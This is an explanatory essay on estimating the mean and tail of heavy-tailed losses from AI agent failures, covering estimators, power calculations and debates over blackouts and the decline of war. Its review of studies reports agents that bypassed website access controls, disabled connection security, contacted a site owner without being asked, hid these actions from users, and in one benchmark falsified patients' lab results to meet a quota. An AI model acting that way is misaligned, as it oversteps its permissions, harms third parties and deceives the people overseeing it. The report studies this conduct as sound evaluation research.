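If losses have a finite variance, the typical error of the sample mean is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the losses and n is the number of failures. Four times as much data therefore halves the error.

With α between 1 and 2 the variance is infinite and the rule fails. The total of n losses then varies by about as much as the largest loss in the record. That loss tends to lie near the value that one failure in n exceeds, which grows in proportion to n^(1/α). Dividing by n gives the error of the average:

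typical error ∝ n^(1/α) / n = n^−(1 − 1/α)

| Tail index | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | 64 times | 1 million times |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 100 billion times |

For the agent in the example, the sample mean misses the true mean by about $2,400 on average after 1,000 failures. Reducing that to $600, a tenth of the true mean, would take more than 4 million failures.

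Replacing the sample average with another estimator can't remove the problem. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) gives a lower bound on the worst-case error of any estimator when the variance may be infinite, and the bound shrinks with n at essentially the slow rate in the table. The paper's proof for the finite-variance case uses two distributions that almost always produce zero but occasionally produce a large number, which is positive for one and equally large but negative for the other. A sample of only zeros could have come from either distribution, so any estimate based on it must be wrong for at least one of them. An evaluator whose record contains no catastrophic failures has much the same difficulty.

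### Taleb's measure of how much data is enough

Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, measures how quickly additional observations steady an average. He starts from M(n), the average distance between the sum of n observations and its expected value, and compares it with the same distance for one observation:

κ = 2 − log n / log(M(n) / M(1))

For a normal distribution, M(n) grows as √n, which makes κ (kappa) zero. For the heaviest tails, M(n) grows almost in proportion to n, so averaging barely helps and κ approaches 1. A Pareto distribution with α = 1.25 has a κ of 0.83 for two observations and 0.79 for 30. κ also works for distributions without a tail index, such as the lognormal. A lognormal has a κ near 0 when its spread is small and near 1 when its spread is very large, so an evaluator who finds that losses are lognormal may still need an enormous number of observations.

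Taleb uses κ to calculate how many observations are needed to make an average as stable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. He gives 120 for a Student t distribution (a bell curve with heavier tails) with α = 3, 543 for a Pareto distribution with the same α, and more than a billion for the "80/20" Pareto, in which a fifth of the cases account for four-fifths of the total.

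Those figures come from a shortcut formula that overstates the requirement. Taleb's definition, applied directly with his exact expression for M(n), gives 44 observations for the Student t instead of 120, and between one and two million for the 80/20 Pareto. His broader point still holds, since we would still need nearly 50,000 failures from the agent with α = 1.2 to match 30 normal observations.

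### Fitting the tail above a threshold

An evaluator can estimate the shape of the tail and calculate the mean from it, instead of waiting for the largest losses to occur. Taleb calls the result a "shadow mean". The evaluator chooses a threshold, averages the losses below it, and fits a tail index to the losses above it. The evaluator then uses the index to calculate a mean for the losses above the threshold, and weights the two means by the share of failures on each side.

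With a threshold of $10,000, a record of 1,000 failures from the example would have about 63 losses in the tail, so the standard error of α would be about 1.2/√63, or 0.15. The table shows the estimated mean when the estimate of α is one standard error too high or too low.

| Estimated α | Mean of losses above $10,000 | Estimated overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | $38,600 | $4,650 |
| 1.2 | $60,000 | $6,000 |
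| 1.05 | $210,000 | $15,500 |
| 1 or less | Infinite | Infinite |

About 6% of such records would give an α of 1 or less. A lower threshold reduces the uncertainty because it includes more losses. If the evaluator knew that the Pareto law held down to $1,000, all 1,000 losses could be used to estimate α, and changing that estimate by one standard error either way would give a mean between about $5,200 and $7,200. But if smaller losses follow a different law, including them distorts the estimate of the tail.

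Analysts have several ways to choose the threshold. Chen and Wang describe plotting the estimated α against the number of losses used and looking for a stretch where the estimate holds steady. For the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, the estimate settles at about 0.85 near the top 5% of the data. Some datasets have no steady stretch. Ahmad and Dobson used a more mechanical procedure on blackouts at five US utilities in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026). They fitted a Pareto law above each candidate threshold, measured the largest gap between the fitted and observed distributions, and kept the threshold with the smallest gap.

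Another common check is to plot the average amount by which losses exceed a threshold against the threshold. The plot should be a straight line if the tail follows a generalized Pareto distribution. Chen and Wang warn that this check fails when the mean is infinite.

### Robust means and capped losses

Robust estimators limit the influence of extreme observations. To calculate a median-of-means, for example, the evaluator randomly splits the record into equal groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. A single $5 million loss then distorts only one group's average.

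For distributions with a finite variance, the median-of-means protects much better against very large errors than the plain average does. By Lugosi and Mendelson's bounds, its guaranteed error with 99% confidence is about 12σ/√n, slightly worse than the plain average's 10σ/√n. With 99.99% confidence, it is 17σ/√n, compared with 100σ/√n for the plain average. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) describes two alternatives with the same square-root rate, the trimmed mean and Catoni's estimator, though Catoni's requires the analyst to know σ.

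The example agent's losses have no finite σ, so those guarantees don't apply. If an evaluator splits the agent's 1,000 failures into ten groups of 100, the median of the ten averages will typically be about $4,000, even lower than the plain average. Most groups contain no very large loss, and the few that do have little effect on the median. Taleb objects to robust statistics for this reason, arguing that a measure may stay steady after an extreme event because it carries no information about such events.

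A capped average replaces every loss above a limit with the limit itself. With a cap of $100,000, the example's mean is about $4,010, and the standard error after 1,000 failures is about $290. This estimate is precise but omits a third of the expected loss. It omits nothing if losses can't exceed the cap, for instance because the agent's permissions prevent it. The capped average is also the right figure for an insurer whose policy has a $100,000 limit, but the agent's owner still bears the part of each loss above the limit.

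### Exceedance rates and CVaR

An evaluator can also report how often losses exceed a stated amount instead of estimating the average. In the example, one failure in 250 costs more than $100,000, so a record of 1,000 failures would contain about four that large, typically between two and six. This exceedance rate has ordinary sampling error even when the mean is infinite, but a loss of $100,001 raises the rate as much as one of $10 million.

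The record also gives little information about losses larger than any it contains. If none of 1,000 failures cost more than $1 million, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of such losses is below 0.3%. The true rate in the example is about a twelfth of that.

CVaR is the average loss in the worst cases, so it measures how severe they are. In the example, the worst 5% of failures each cost at least about $12,100 and average about $73,000. They account for 61% of the overall mean and nearly all of its sampling error. Estimating CVaR therefore means estimating the most uncertain part of the mean from 50 losses instead of 1,000.

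Power companies face the same problem. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, estimated what blackouts cost customers of five US utilities and found tail indices between 0.73 and 1.47. They concluded that companies could still use value at risk, the loss at which the worst share of outcomes begins, but that CVaR, the mean loss within that share, "cannot be applied". Even when they assumed a maximum possible blackout, which makes CVaR finite, they had far too few events to estimate the mean cost of the large ones.

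### Averaging logarithms

Taking the logarithm of each loss before averaging reduces the influence of the largest losses. If losses follow a Pareto law, the logarithm of a loss divided by the minimum follows an exponential distribution, whose mean is 1/α and whose variance is always finite. The square-root rule therefore applies to the average of the logarithms.

Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, applied this idea to six years of records from a utility in the northeastern United States. They grouped power-line outages that overlapped in time into events and called an event large if it included at least 10 outages. Their index adds up the logarithms of the sizes Nᵢ of the large events and divides by the number of years:

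index = (1 / years) × Σ ln(Nᵢ / 9.5)

The 9.5 is the threshold with a small correction for counting in whole numbers. The tail index was 1.3. The utility had 93 large events a year with an average logarithm of 0.769, and multiplying these gives an index of 71.5. To get the standard error down to 10% of this index, the utility needs 199 large events, or about two years of data. Without the logarithm, it needs 1,090 events, or almost 12 years of data, even if we assume that no event can exceed 5,000 outages (the largest on record had 1,540).

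A Pareto-type law fitted best above 16 to 20 outages, but the study used a threshold of 10 to keep enough events to compare causes and seasons.

The average logarithm of the losses does not, alone, give the total loss. It corresponds to the geometric mean, which is about $2,300 for the agent in the example. Multiplying that by a million failures gives $2.3 billion, but the expected total is $6 billion. Logarithms also treat equal percentage changes alike, so halving a $10 million loss lowers the average logarithm exactly as much as halving a $10,000 loss.

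This affects how a company would use the index to set priorities. Events caused mainly by trees contributed 45.3 to the utility's index and those caused by weather only 9.6, although the weather events tended to be larger. Ahmad and Dobson infer that a 10% cut in outages from tree events would prevent more outages than a 10% cut from weather events. But a 10% cut lowers the logarithm by the same amount for every event that stays above the threshold, so the index falls more for trees because tree events are more frequent. To find out which cut prevents more outages, the utility also needs the average size of each kind of event, which the index uses logarithms to avoid estimating.

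### When the assumed tail is wrong

An estimated mean can be wrong for two reasons. The first is sampling error, which arises because another record from the same agent would contain different losses. It shrinks as the record grows. The second is a wrong assumption about the shape of the tail, which recording more failures of ordinary size does little to correct. The standard errors in the threshold example cover only sampling error, because they assume that losses above $10,000 follow a Pareto distribution.

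The amount of data needed to estimate the average can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. Ahmad and Dobson fitted both a Pareto law and a lognormal to the same large events in utility data on customer minutes without power, cutting both off at a month-long blackout of the whole system. They calculated how much data each utility would need to estimate its yearly total from large events with a standard error of 10%. A utility in western Massachusetts would need 110,000 events (about 1,900 years of data) under the Pareto law and 7,700 events (about 135 years) under the lognormal. Another, mainly in the Boston area, would need about 450 years of data under the Pareto law and 20 under the lognormal. An evaluator should therefore calculate the mean under every tail that fits the data reasonably well and report the range, instead of choosing one tail and reporting its standard error.

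A bootstrap interval makes a strong assumption about the tail, even though the analyst doesn't have to choose a shape for the loss distribution. To build one, the analyst draws losses at random from the record, returning each to the pool before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. The analyst repeats this thousands of times, averages each new sample and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Because every new sample contains only losses from the original record, the method gives zero probability to any loss larger than the largest one observed.

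If a tester has seen only the ordinary $50 failures of Generation B, the invented agent with rare $200,000 failures, every bootstrap sample averages $50. The interval then runs from $50 to $50, while the true mean severity is $449.90. In the example with α = 1.2, the largest of 1,000 losses is typically around $430,000. Losses above that amount account for about 30% of the true mean, but resampling a record with that maximum can't produce them. An analyst can instead draw the new samples from a fitted Pareto tail, which can produce larger losses, but the interval's accuracy then depends on how well the fitted tail matches the true one.

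## Do larger or newer models make fewer but worse errors?

A newer model could make fewer errors but have a higher mean severity if it stopped making small errors and still made large ones. Anthropic's description of Claude Mythos Preview fits this pattern, but Rabanser and colleagues found far fewer violations in newer models with little change in severity. To show that the pattern is general, researchers would have to measure frequency and severity separately for many models on the same tasks.

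### Grading factual errors like earthquakes

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models 10,000 factual questions in eight fields, including law, finance and biology. Two language models graded each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A correct answer scores 0, while errors score 1 for a wrong middle name, 2 for the wrong year for a major event, 3 for citing the wrong law, and 4 for inventing a court case.

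Wang summarized each model's errors with a law from earthquake statistics, under which earthquakes become rarer by a constant factor with each step in magnitude:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

N(m) is the number of errors of grade m or above, a reflects the total number of errors, and b is the slope. If b is 1, N(m) falls tenfold with each whole grade. If b is lower, N(m) falls more slowly as the grade rises. Wang fitted the line only to errors above a cutoff, which an algorithm chose separately for each model.

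Models with similar error rates often had different slopes. On human scoring, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other and slopes whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. On the model judges' scores, 31 pairs met both conditions. A simpler check that doesn't use slopes supports the result, since 58 pairs with similar error rates differed significantly in how often the models made errors of grade 3 or above. Error rate alone is therefore not enough to judge how severe a model's errors are.

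Wang also found that among dense models, which use all their parameters for every word they produce, larger models had heavier upper tails. The rank correlation between size and b was −0.56 on the judges' scores (14 models) and −0.86 on human scores (11 models), where −1 would mean b fell with every increase in size. Wang concludes that larger models make fewer small slips, but a higher share of their errors are catastrophic fabrications.

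### Why the slope is weak evidence

The correlation between model size and b changes sign with the cutoff. It was +0.84 when Wang fitted every model from grade 1.5 upward, so larger models had lighter tails. The negative correlation shrank to −0.20, which is not statistically significant, once Wang accounted for differences in error rate.

Using a separate cutoff for each model can create a false difference between them. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a slope of 0.94 with a cutoff of 2.5, while its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a slope of 0.60 with a cutoff of 0.5. With a shared cutoff, their slopes differed by only 0.006. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, both with 27 billion parameters, also had similar slopes once Wang used a shared cutoff. Neither comparison shows that the newer version has a heavier tail.

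Wang's main example has the same problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got about 59% of the questions wrong, but their slopes were 0.655 and 1.122. DeepSeek-V3.2's lower slope makes its tail appear heavier. The table compares the slopes with the judges' actual counts on a subset of about 4,000 questions.

| Model | b | Error rate | Errors of grade 2 or above, per 1,000 questions | Errors of grade 3 or above, per 1,000 questions |
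|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.05 | 45% | 275 | 53 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.98 | 39% | 306 | 63 |
| Ministral-14B | 1.12 | 59% | 100 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.96 | 63% | 80 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.66 | 59% | 69 | 4.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B each made about 17 errors of grade 3 or above, but DeepSeek-V3.2 made fewer of grade 2 or above. The two smallest models made errors of grade 3 or above roughly ten times as often as the larger three. In these counts, the larger models made more errors overall but milder ones, the reverse of the supposed trade-off. The small models' figures are less reliable because one of the two judges often failed to grade their answers. On all 10,000 questions, the five models' error rates are closer together, between 56% and 63%.

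Wang's account of the human scores is also incomplete. Three raters graded 519 answers from 15 models, about 35 per model. Fifteen models form only 105 pairs, so the result for 210 pairs must come from other scores. Wang mentions 186,521 human-consensus scores without explaining who produced them. The slopes in the main example, which Wang attributes to human scoring, also appear in a table of the judges' results. Wang reports a human-only check of the size correlation in the main text but calls such a check "not yet feasible" in an appendix.

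The ranking of models by slope depends on fine distinctions between grades. When Wang merged the nine grades into seven levels, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original, and with five levels the correlation was 0.16. But in a pilot, a human rater reliably told apart only six of the nine grades, and about a third of the judges' grade-2 verdicts were too high, according to a human check. Model judges may also rank kinds of error differently from people. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people rated color errors about 20 points less severe than age errors, while GPT-4o's ratings for the two did not differ significantly.

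Wang tried to predict rare, severe errors from common, small ones, but failed. Wang fitted b to each model's errors on the easiest questions and used it to predict how many errors of grade 3 or above the model would make on the hardest. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the true count for only four of the 21 models and far too low for the other 17. Predicted and actual counts had a rank correlation of 0.44, well below Wang's preset target of 0.75.

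A scale that stops at 4 can't establish a true heavy tail, as Wang acknowledges. An invented court case scores 4 whether it embarrasses a student or loses a billion-dollar lawsuit. Wang uses "heavy-tailed" to mean only that the counts fall more slowly than an exponential curve across the eight grades above zero. A pure power law was not the best fit for any model.

The benchmark also grades factual answers, not actions. A wrong answer usually does harm only if someone relies on it, while an agent can do harm directly, for example by deleting a database.

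### From grades to money

Whether errors with a given slope have a finite average cost depends on the price of each grade. Suppose each grade costs k times as much as the one below it. An error of grade m then costs x = c × kᵐ, where c is a base amount. Solving for m and putting it into Wang's line turns the slope into a Pareto tail with this index:

α = b / log₁₀ k

| Cost of each grade relative to the last | α for DeepSeek-V3.2 (b = 0.655) | α for Ministral-14B (b = 1.122) |
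|---|---|---|
| 3.16 times | 1.31 | 2.24 |
| 10 times | 0.655 | 1.12 |
| 100 times | 0.33 | 0.56 |

With DeepSeek-V3.2's slope, the mean loss is infinite if each grade costs more than about 4.5 times the one before, so it is infinite at a factor of 10 but finite at 3.16. If each grade instead adds a fixed amount, such as $1,000, the tail in dollars is only exponential. Wang did not assign dollar values to the grades, so we can't tell from the data which assumption is right. An infinite mean also requires extending the line beyond grade 4, where there are no data.

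Even within the observed grades, which of two models does more damage can also depend on the prices assigned to errors. Mistral's Ministral-14B and Mistral-Small-4-119B had error rates of about 59% and 58%. The larger model made fewer errors of grade 2 or above (71 versus 100 per 1,000 questions) but more of grade 3.5 or above (2.5 versus 0.75). In this illustration, an error of grade 1.5 costs $1 and milder errors cost nothing.

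| Cost of each grade relative to the last | Ministral-14B, cost per question | Mistral-Small-4-119B, cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| 3.16 times | $0.33 | $0.26 |
| 10 times | $0.69 | $0.77 |

The larger model causes smaller losses if severe errors are moderately more harmful than mild ones, but larger losses if they are far more harmful. It seems to make fewer but worse errors, at least above the mildest grades. However, the difference in the most severe errors comes from about ten errors by one model and three by the other.

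### What agents do after an ordinary error

In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), Jha, Triedman and colleagues at Cornell University studied agents' actions instead of their answers. They gave agents simple tasks, such as summarizing a file, and introduced an ordinary error, like a missing file or a refused website connection. They call unsafe behavior that follows such an error an "accidental meltdown" if nobody is attacking or misleading the agent.

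A language model labeled 13 kinds of unsafe behavior in the agents' logs and graded each instance low, medium or high. Medium means a broader or non-negligible risk, and high means a substantial consequence for privacy, security or safety. The agent showed at least one behavior of medium or high severity in 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%). The agents did not tell the user about roughly half of these behaviors.

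In one run, a website blocked the download of a data file because it had received too many requests. The agent opened the site owner's résumé through another service, found an email address and used a simulated email tool to ask the owner for the file. In a trial run during setup, an agent that couldn't find one text file on a researcher's website downloaded every text file from the researcher's public code repositories. One of them contained an AI safety test with requests for bioweapon instructions. OpenAI blocked the account, and campus security eventually became involved.

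The grading seems fairly reliable. Experts agreed with the grading model on 89% of severity grades, and in 406 successful runs without a planted error, the model found one medium-severity behavior and no high-severity ones. But all 2,000 test runs contained a planted error, so the 64.9% rate doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave at work. The rate varied by type of error, from about 11% when a script needed missing software to 92% when a website was limiting requests.

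Five of the 13 unsafe behaviors became more common in more capable models, rising with each step from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and with size among the three GPT-5.4 models. The five included searching the web for hidden copies of a file, getting around a website's access controls and switching off connection security. Jha and colleagues see signs of an "inverse scaling law", in which more capable models are more prone to meltdowns, but caution that they had few runs for models other than GPT-5.

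Jha and colleagues graded the severity of each behavior but pooled medium and high grades when they compared models, so a model whose unsafe behaviors were all medium would look the same as one whose behaviors were all high. The rise shows that more capable models did some unsafe things more often, not that they made fewer but worse errors. The share of runs with at least two such behaviors also tended to rise with size and capability. That suggests more harm per affected run, but two needless web searches can do less damage than one leaked password.

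A small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8 comes closer to showing fewer but worse errors. In four of the error situations, the agent showed medium- or high-severity behavior in 53 of 80 runs (66%), compared with rates of 70% to 92% in the main study's runs of the same situations. Jha and colleagues describe Opus 4.8's meltdowns as "more capable and creative", but they give no separate severity figures to show that those meltdowns were worse. The pilot also used a different agent system, Claude Code.

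### Old and new versions on the same tasks

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families. It placed agents in 40 simulated workplaces where breaking rules would help them meet a target. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One agent rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 patients in the database. A panel of language models scored each run from 0 to 5, with 3 or more meaning an intentional violation.

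No family's newer model had a lower violation rate but a higher mean severity than its older one. Both figures fell in five families, including Claude Opus and Gemini Pro. Both rose for Grok and GPT, the only two families whose change in violation rate clearly exceeded sampling noise. For Kimi and the smaller Qwen model, the violation rate rose slightly while mean severity fell.

These results don't rule out the trade-off, because Li and colleagues averaged severity over all runs, including those without a violation. Suppose violations fell from 40% to 20% of runs while their average severity rose from 3 to 5, and all other runs scored 0. Mean severity over all runs would still fall, from 1.2 to 1.0.

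In the published figures, GPT-5.5 committed violations in 17 of 80 runs (21.2%), and its severity score averaged 0.71 over all runs. Its violations therefore averaged at most about 3.4, near the bottom of the 3-to-5 range. GPT-5.1 had a violation rate of 6.3%, so the newer model broke rules more often, but its violations can't have been much worse on average on this scale.

The clearest apparent case of fewer but worse errors is in AI-written code. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler used software from their employer, Sonar, to check programs that two successive Claude models wrote for the same 4,442 tasks.

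| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs per 1,000 lines of code | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Total bugs | 352 | 423 |
| Share of bugs in the most severe grade | 7.1% | 13.7% |
| Bugs in the most severe grade | 25 | 58 |

Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer bugs per line than the older model, but a larger share of them were severe. It also wrote 29% more code for the same tasks, so it made more bugs per task. For a company that pays for completed tasks, the newer model's errors were therefore both more frequent and more severe. This comparison covers two models from 2025 and bugs in undeployed code.

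In another comparison of code, the newer model made fewer errors overall and fewer severe ones. *Broken by Default* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 wrote vulnerable code for 54.0% of 500 prompts, compared with 62.4% for the older GPT-4o. The number of critical findings fell by about the same proportion, from 166 to 142.

Capability does not reliably predict severity either. The two most capable models in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) were both versions of Qwen3-235B, but one was robustly safe and the other was among the models with the most severe failures. In *LiveClawBench* (2026), the most capable model scored 51.3 out of 100 for safety, below GLM-5.1's 59.5. That score comes from only 12 cases, and it doesn't isolate severity because it combines task completion with a deduction for unsafe behavior.

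Together, these studies don't support a general rule that larger or newer models make fewer but worse errors. A few comparisons show that pattern, but in one it depends on a handful of severe errors, and in another it depends on counting bugs per line. The studies do support the claim that the frequency and severity of errors can change separately.

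## How much data would show that the tail has thinned between model generations?

A claim that a new generation's tail has thinned can mean either that severe failures have become rarer or that those that still happen do less damage. These claims need separate tests, and testing the claim about damage takes far more data.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level, where the test reports a difference in 5% of cases where none exists. A test with low power will probably find no change whether or not the agent has improved, so that result is weak evidence that nothing changed.

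In the invented examples below, a severe failure is one that costs more than $10,000, and the older generation has one per 10,000 tasks.

### Have severe failures become rarer?

Suppose both generations run the same number of tasks and have N severe failures between them. If the rate has not changed, each failure is equally likely to have come from either generation, like the toss of a fair coin. If the newer generation's rate is half the older one's, two-thirds of the failures should come from the older generation. The evaluator therefore needs enough tosses to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads two-thirds of the time:

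N = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) / (2/3 − 1/2)]² ≈ 68

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5% (counting changes in either direction), and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The 1.96 multiplies the standard deviation of a single toss of the fair coin, and the 0.84 multiplies that of the biased coin. About 45 of the 68 failures would come from the older generation and 23 from the newer one, so each generation has to run about 450,000 tasks.

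The formula uses a normal curve in place of the exact binomial distribution, which raises the requirement to about 72. It also assumes that failures are independent and that each generation's rate is constant. Detecting smaller improvements takes far more data.

| Fall in the rate of severe failures | Severe failures needed, both generations | Tasks per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 80,000 |
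| 50% | 68 | 450,000 |
| 25% | 380 | 2.2 million |
| 10% | 2,800 | 15 million |

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A new generation may have no severe failures in testing. If its true rate of severe failures per task is p, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tasks without a severe failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

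After 10,000 clean tasks, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which is three times the older generation's rate. It takes 60,000 clean tasks to bring the limit down to half the older rate. But an agent whose true rate was half the older generation's would have only a 5% chance of completing 60,000 tasks without a severe failure. An agent would need a rate of about one in 270,000, or 27 times lower than the older generation's, to have an 80% chance of doing so. The rule can therefore confirm a huge improvement but will usually miss a moderate one. It also gives no upper limit on the loss from the first severe failure.

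### Have the remaining severe failures become smaller?

To compare sizes, the evaluator can estimate the tail index α for each generation with Hill's estimator, which uses the average logarithm of the losses above a threshold, and test whether α has risen. If k losses above the threshold follow a Pareto law, the standard error of the estimate is about α/√k. To detect a rise from 1.2 to 1.5, each generation needs this many losses above the threshold:

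k = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.2² + 1.5²) / (1.5 − 1.2)² ≈ 320

Showing this change in the tail takes about 320 severe failures per generation, or 3.2 million tasks per generation if one task in 10,000 fails severely. The calculation assumes that losses above $10,000 follow a Pareto law exactly, that the evaluator chose the threshold in advance, and that both generations have the same number of severe failures. It also assumes that the errors in the estimates of α are normally distributed. That last assumption matters little here, because the same calculation on the logarithm of α gives 315 severe failures per generation.

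A rise in α from 1.2 to 1.5 cuts the average severe loss from $60,000 to $30,000. Halving the rate of severe failures would save the company the same amount, but the evaluator could detect it with about a seventh as many tasks. A rise from 1.2 to 1.3 would cut the average severe loss to about $43,000, but detecting it would take about 25 million tasks per generation.

An evaluator could avoid estimating α by counting only losses above $100,000, which become half as frequent when α rises from 1.2 to 1.5. But those losses are so rare that the evaluator would need to run about 7 million tasks per generation. Hill's estimator requires fewer tasks because it uses the size of every loss above $10,000.

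Wang compared the severity slopes of DeepSeek-V3.1 and V3.2 on 10,000 questions and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.87), so even a large test can fail to show one.

### What weakens the tests

These figures are all best cases. Chen and Wang give a rough guideline of using the largest 1% to 5% of observations for Hill's estimator, so 320 tail losses would require 6,400 to 32,000 recorded failures. Lowering the threshold gives more data but risks biasing the estimate, and trying several thresholds and reporting the most favorable one raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

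Severe failures may also come in clusters, for instance when one defect affects many copies of an agent. If they always come in groups of five, the evaluator needs about 68 groups, or 340 failures, to detect a halved rate. An evaluator who treats these failures as independent will find a change about 38% of the time when the rate hasn't changed. Chen and Wang note that Hill's estimator can also be sensitive to dependence between successive losses.

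Companies often give a better agent more valuable work. Suppose the newer generation fails half as often, but each failure costs twice as much because the accounts it handles are twice as large. With α at 1.2, doubling every loss makes a failure 2.3 times as likely to cost more than $10,000, so failures above that amount become about 15% more frequent. Hill's estimator would show no change, because doubling every loss leaves α the same. Running both generations at the same time and assigning tasks to them at random would prevent this problem. In public records, a change in the share of incidents that companies report can also look like a change in the failure rate.

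Checking the results repeatedly causes more false alarms. If nothing has changed between generations, an evaluator who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data, and stops at the first significant result, will still report a change about 14% of the time. To keep the overall rate at 5%, the evaluator can plan the five checks in advance and test at about the 1.6% level each time.

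### The debate over the decline of war

Scholars of war face the same problem with two centuries of data. No war since 1945 has come close to the size of either world war, and scholars disagree about whether this reflects a real change or luck. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, calculated that the postwar peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change.

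*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) shows how to test whether a tail has thinned, using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Clauset called the top quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, large. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changed, keeping the real starting dates and drawing each war's size at random from the full list. About 62% of those histories contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the postwar one. The postwar pattern would have to continue for about 100 more years to become statistically significant. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

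The wait is so long because large wars are rare. Their rate roughly halved, as in the agent example, but with only 24 wars, a simple binomial test that allows for the unequal lengths of the two periods would detect a true halving only about a fifth of the time.

A change in the tail index would be even harder to detect. Clauset estimated a density exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07 from the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.53. The error matches the α/√k formula. Detecting a 25% rise in the index, such as from 1.2 to 1.5, would take more than 1,000 years of wars before the change and as many years after it.

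Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar view from 565 conflicts over two millennia. Conflicts with at least 5 million casualties were 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. They argued that sixty years without such a conflict is far too short to show a decline. If these conflicts start at random once every 93 years on average, about 52% of gaps would last at least 60 years. They write in the paper that the data are neither for nor against a change, but they go further in the abstract, where they write that the results are at odds with claims of a long peace.

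Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, replied that failing to reject "no change" does not show that nothing changed. The data fit equally well with wars of more than 5 million battle deaths having become extremely rare after 1945. They also criticized Cirillo and Taleb for withholding their data and for testing two millennia as a whole instead of looking for a break. They pointed out that if a coin lands heads half the time for 500 tosses and 30% of the time for the next 65, a test on all 565 would probably miss the change.

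Their own tests measure each war by battle deaths per 100,000 people in the world. The Second World War was the largest of 362 wars up to 1945, and none of the 212 later wars matched it. If each later war had a 1 in 362 chance of being that large, the probability of seeing none is:

(1 − 1/362)²¹² ≈ 56%

The same calculation gives 31% for wars at least as large as the First World War and 17% for wars at least as large as the American Civil War. Spagat and van Weezel say these results lean toward a decline but don't establish one. Even the 17% figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats a rate based on three wars as exact. If those three wars were equally likely to fall anywhere in the list of 574, all three would be among the first 362 about 25% of the time.

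The evidence for a decline is much stronger if the break is placed in 1950 instead of 1945, because the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War then fall in the earlier period. With the 1950 break, Spagat and van Weezel often rejected "no change" at the 5% level and sometimes at the 1% level. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modeled the whole distribution of battle deaths and also found 1950 the most likely turning point. But Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that the break could have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. Because moving the boundary can change the result, an evaluator comparing generations of agents should fix it before looking at the losses.

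Spagat and van Weezel's result also depends on dividing deaths by world population. Clauset objects that this assumes a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier, and that population has grown so fast that the division nearly always produces an apparent decline. Spagat and van Weezel defend deaths per capita as the right measure of an average person's risk of dying in war. They accept that this risk may have changed even if the absolute sizes of wars have not. Similarly, an agent's loss per task can fall while total losses rise because companies use it more.

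The strongest evidence of a decline concerns how often wars start. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and van Weezel examined 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and found that the rate of new wars fell dramatically after 1950. They argue that Clauset's data make the 19th century look too peaceful because the data include only wars between states that Britain or France recognized, so none are listed in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913. Gaps like this in the early record can hide a real improvement. The evidence that the tail changed shape is much weaker. When Spagat and van Weezel fitted power laws to the absolute sizes of wars between states, the exponent was 1.54 before 1945 and 1.55 after.

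### Pooling generations

Analysts can sometimes use fewer events if they add other information. In *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset told Nautilus that a model including where wars happened, who fought them and why might shorten the 100 to 140 years. For agents, an analyst could use data from several earlier generations in a hierarchical model, which treats each generation's α as a draw from a common distribution. A generation with few severe losses then gets an estimate close to the average of the others.

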